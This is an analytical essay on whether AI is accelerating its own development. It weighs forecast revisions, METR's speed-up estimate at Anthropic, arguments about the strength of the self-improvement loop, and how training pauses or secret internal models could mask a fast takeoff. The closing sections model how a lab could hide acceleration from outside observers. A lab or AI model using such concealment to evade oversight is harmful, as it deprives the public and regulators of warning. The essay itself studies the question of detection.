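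Uplift, the part of the scenario that bears most on recursive acceleration, was far behind. Second Thoughts, a blog, pointed out that by the graders' own estimate uplift stood at only 17% of the prediction, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. A reply on the same page said that laboratory revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but someone who expected no takeoff could have predicted fast revenue growth just as easily, so it is much weaker evidence about feedback than uplift is.

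The 2025 grades are also a weak test of the takeoff, because the scenario expected AI to contribute little to research that year. It could be wrong about 2027 even if it was right about 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if growth in compute and staff slowed as they expected.

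### The revisions of 2026

The group changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reason for the change was METR's newer, faster horizon trend. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, so he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That requirement is a judgement. Cutting it to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take more than a year and a half if the horizon doubled every year, or about six months if it doubled every four months.

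By August, the forecast dates had barely moved. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added uplift and revenue as measures, partly because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Lifland and colleagues then changed their forecasts within days of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

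A result to which a model gave less than 4% is good evidence that something in the model was wrong, provided the result is right. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a true speed-up of at least 1.7x. Suppose also that METR would report a figure that high in 80% of the cases where it was true and 10% of those where it wasn't. METR's report should then raise the forecaster's probability to

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25

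or 25%. One of the group's methods instead keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, which amounts to treating that estimate as certain. This method gives the earliest date of all for replacing human researchers, with a median of February 2027.

Simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of them start from Anthropic's own data or METR's reading of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If companies still rely on human researchers at the end of 2027, and there has been no major slowdown before then, that will count heavily against the group's current forecast.

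### Forecasters who expected less

Some sceptical forecasts may also have been too low. According to the blogger Zvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. But if the overall acceleration at Anthropic was 1.3x, the low end of what METR considers plausible, AI's added contribution would be about 1.2x, which is within Greenblatt's range.

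Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a clearer error. Redwood had assumed that time horizons would be about four times longer on large software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's suite. They now seem to be about 20 times longer, and more than 100 times is plausible. Recognizing the error led to a forecast of faster progress in 2026, but the error concerned the kind of work where a feedback loop could most easily stay limited to a narrow range of tasks.

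Other forecasts have not yet been resolved. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued in April 2025 that *AI 2027* would not come true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" as a more precise, testable claim and called it unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues note that in May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help.

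The threefold acceleration in METR's pilot requires a two-year period before 2029 with as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute is the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up compute to match a newer model without new algorithms. A doubled pace at one company does not settle whether this threshold will be met. If Anthropic's pace in the year to October 2026 was twice the 2018 to 2024 average, the following year would have to reach four times that average for the two years to qualify.

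The pilot was too small to represent expert opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a larger panel from the Forecasting Research Institute that has surveyed experts repeatedly since June 2025. Its first three waves covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and social effects, so they tested takeoff indirectly at best. Repeated surveys do record what experts expected at the time, so later comparisons don't rely on memory.

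Forecasters have erred in both directions on nearer-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey about 2025 in which half the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half. Neither error is much evidence about whether AI was speeding up its own development.

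### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) makes the most quantitative case against a fast takeoff. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress and thinks AI may become superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics, where a machine can check its own work. But he doubts that this progress will lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough, because improving AI brings diminishing returns at every step.

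The economists' model can produce a similar range. Their rough calibration gives the loop a strength of 0.56. If labour is only a third of research inputs, the same fourfold gain for staff gives a strength of 0.19, which is about 5 times too weak. If the true gain is also only twofold, the loop is more than 10 times too weak.

Believers in fast takeoff can reply that these figures are averages since early 2025, and that the loop is getting stronger. Naam's September argument also relied on the lack of any sign of acceleration, and METR has since found one. Naam responded in November that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the frontier. He also cites Imas and Garicano, whose analysis suggests that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it, though they leave AI's share open.

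METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but that does not fully answer the objection. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports a similar objection from other sceptics, that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. A laboratory can spend that money on experiments and on running agents while training compute grows at its usual pace. To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to publish how quickly each kind of compute grew.

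A more fundamental reply is that the strength of today's loop is a poor guide to its strength once AI can do research without people. If AI did all the research and doubling the number of AI researchers doubled research effort, the strength of the loop would equal the return to research, r. The loop would still be 5 to 10 times too weak only if r were 0.1 to 0.2. Forethought's range for r, which already allows for fixed hardware, is 0.5 to 2.

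But doubling the number of agents may not double research effort. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel helps them solve many problems sooner but does much less to solve harder ones, and that the gains may stop altogether. If research effort grows with the number of agents raised to a power p, the strength of the loop is r × p, leaving aside any gain from better agents. If p were 0.2, ten times as many agents would raise research effort by less than 60%, and with r at 1 the loop would be five times too weak.

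The main quantity to measure is therefore p. Trammell's proposed experiment with progressively larger groups of agents could measure it, provided the problems came from real research. Naam acknowledges having less experimental data than he would like. If p were close to 1 on real research, most of his case against the full-automation version would fail. A low p would be one of the few present-day observations that count strongly against it.

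The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, replies differently by comparing AI research to mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a claimed solution of one of the field's most famous open problems in 2026. He thinks both fields reward persistence in making many fairly easy advances. The analogy is weaker for ideas that take a large training run to check, however persistent the agent is.

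### Pauses and secret models

A short pause in training can make progress look slower than it is, which can hide the start of an acceleration but not a fast takeoff. If the underlying pace rises by 20% but a laboratory stops training for two months of the year, its yearly gain is 1.2 × 10/12 = 1 times the old one, so the yearly figures show no change. If the pace doubles, the yearly gain is still about 1.7 times the old one, even with the same pause.

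Counting only the months of active training would not fully correct for this, because researchers can keep developing methods during a pause and the next model then benefits from all of them at once. Comparing the last model before the pause with one trained a full development cycle after the pause would give a fairer estimate.

A pause in the use of agents could show how much AI contributes to algorithmic progress. If people kept working without agents and progress fell by half, AI had probably been responsible for a large part of the pace. The drop would overstate AI's contribution at first, because staff who have organised their work around agents need time to adjust.

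Lifland and colleagues' dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition is reasonable, but they would need to define "substantial" in advance. Otherwise they could blame a failed forecast on almost any interruption.

Secrecy hides more than pauses do. Suppose a company's internal models gain 30 points a year and the delay between training and release keeps growing. Then

public growth = 30 × (1 − d)

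where d is the number of years by which the delay grows each year. For the public trend to stay at 15 points, d must be 0.5, so the delay must grow by six months every year. After two years, the company would be releasing models a full year further behind its best ones than before. It could hide a doubling for some time, but competitors, departing staff or outside evaluators would probably notice a gap that large. Hiding a tenfold acceleration in this way would require d to be 0.9, which would mean almost no improvement from what the company had already trained.

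This weakens the evidence from a steady public index, especially over periods shorter than a year. It is also why CSET's expert workshop called increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though its participants disagreed about how likely such scenarios are.

Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This is weaker evidence than a statement that Anthropic had already met that definition, because the wording is cautious and a company about to sell shares has reason to warn investors of anything that might happen.

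When evidence is redacted, outsiders can judge it only by how much they trust the people who saw it. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible, and Zvi wants Congress to obtain METR's full report. Less drastically, a laboratory and an outside evaluator could publish cut-offs before the measurement, such as a 15% gain in research effort per ECI point. The evaluator could later announce only whether each reading was above or below its cut-off. This would reveal very little about the laboratory's methods and prevent either side from choosing the test after seeing the result.
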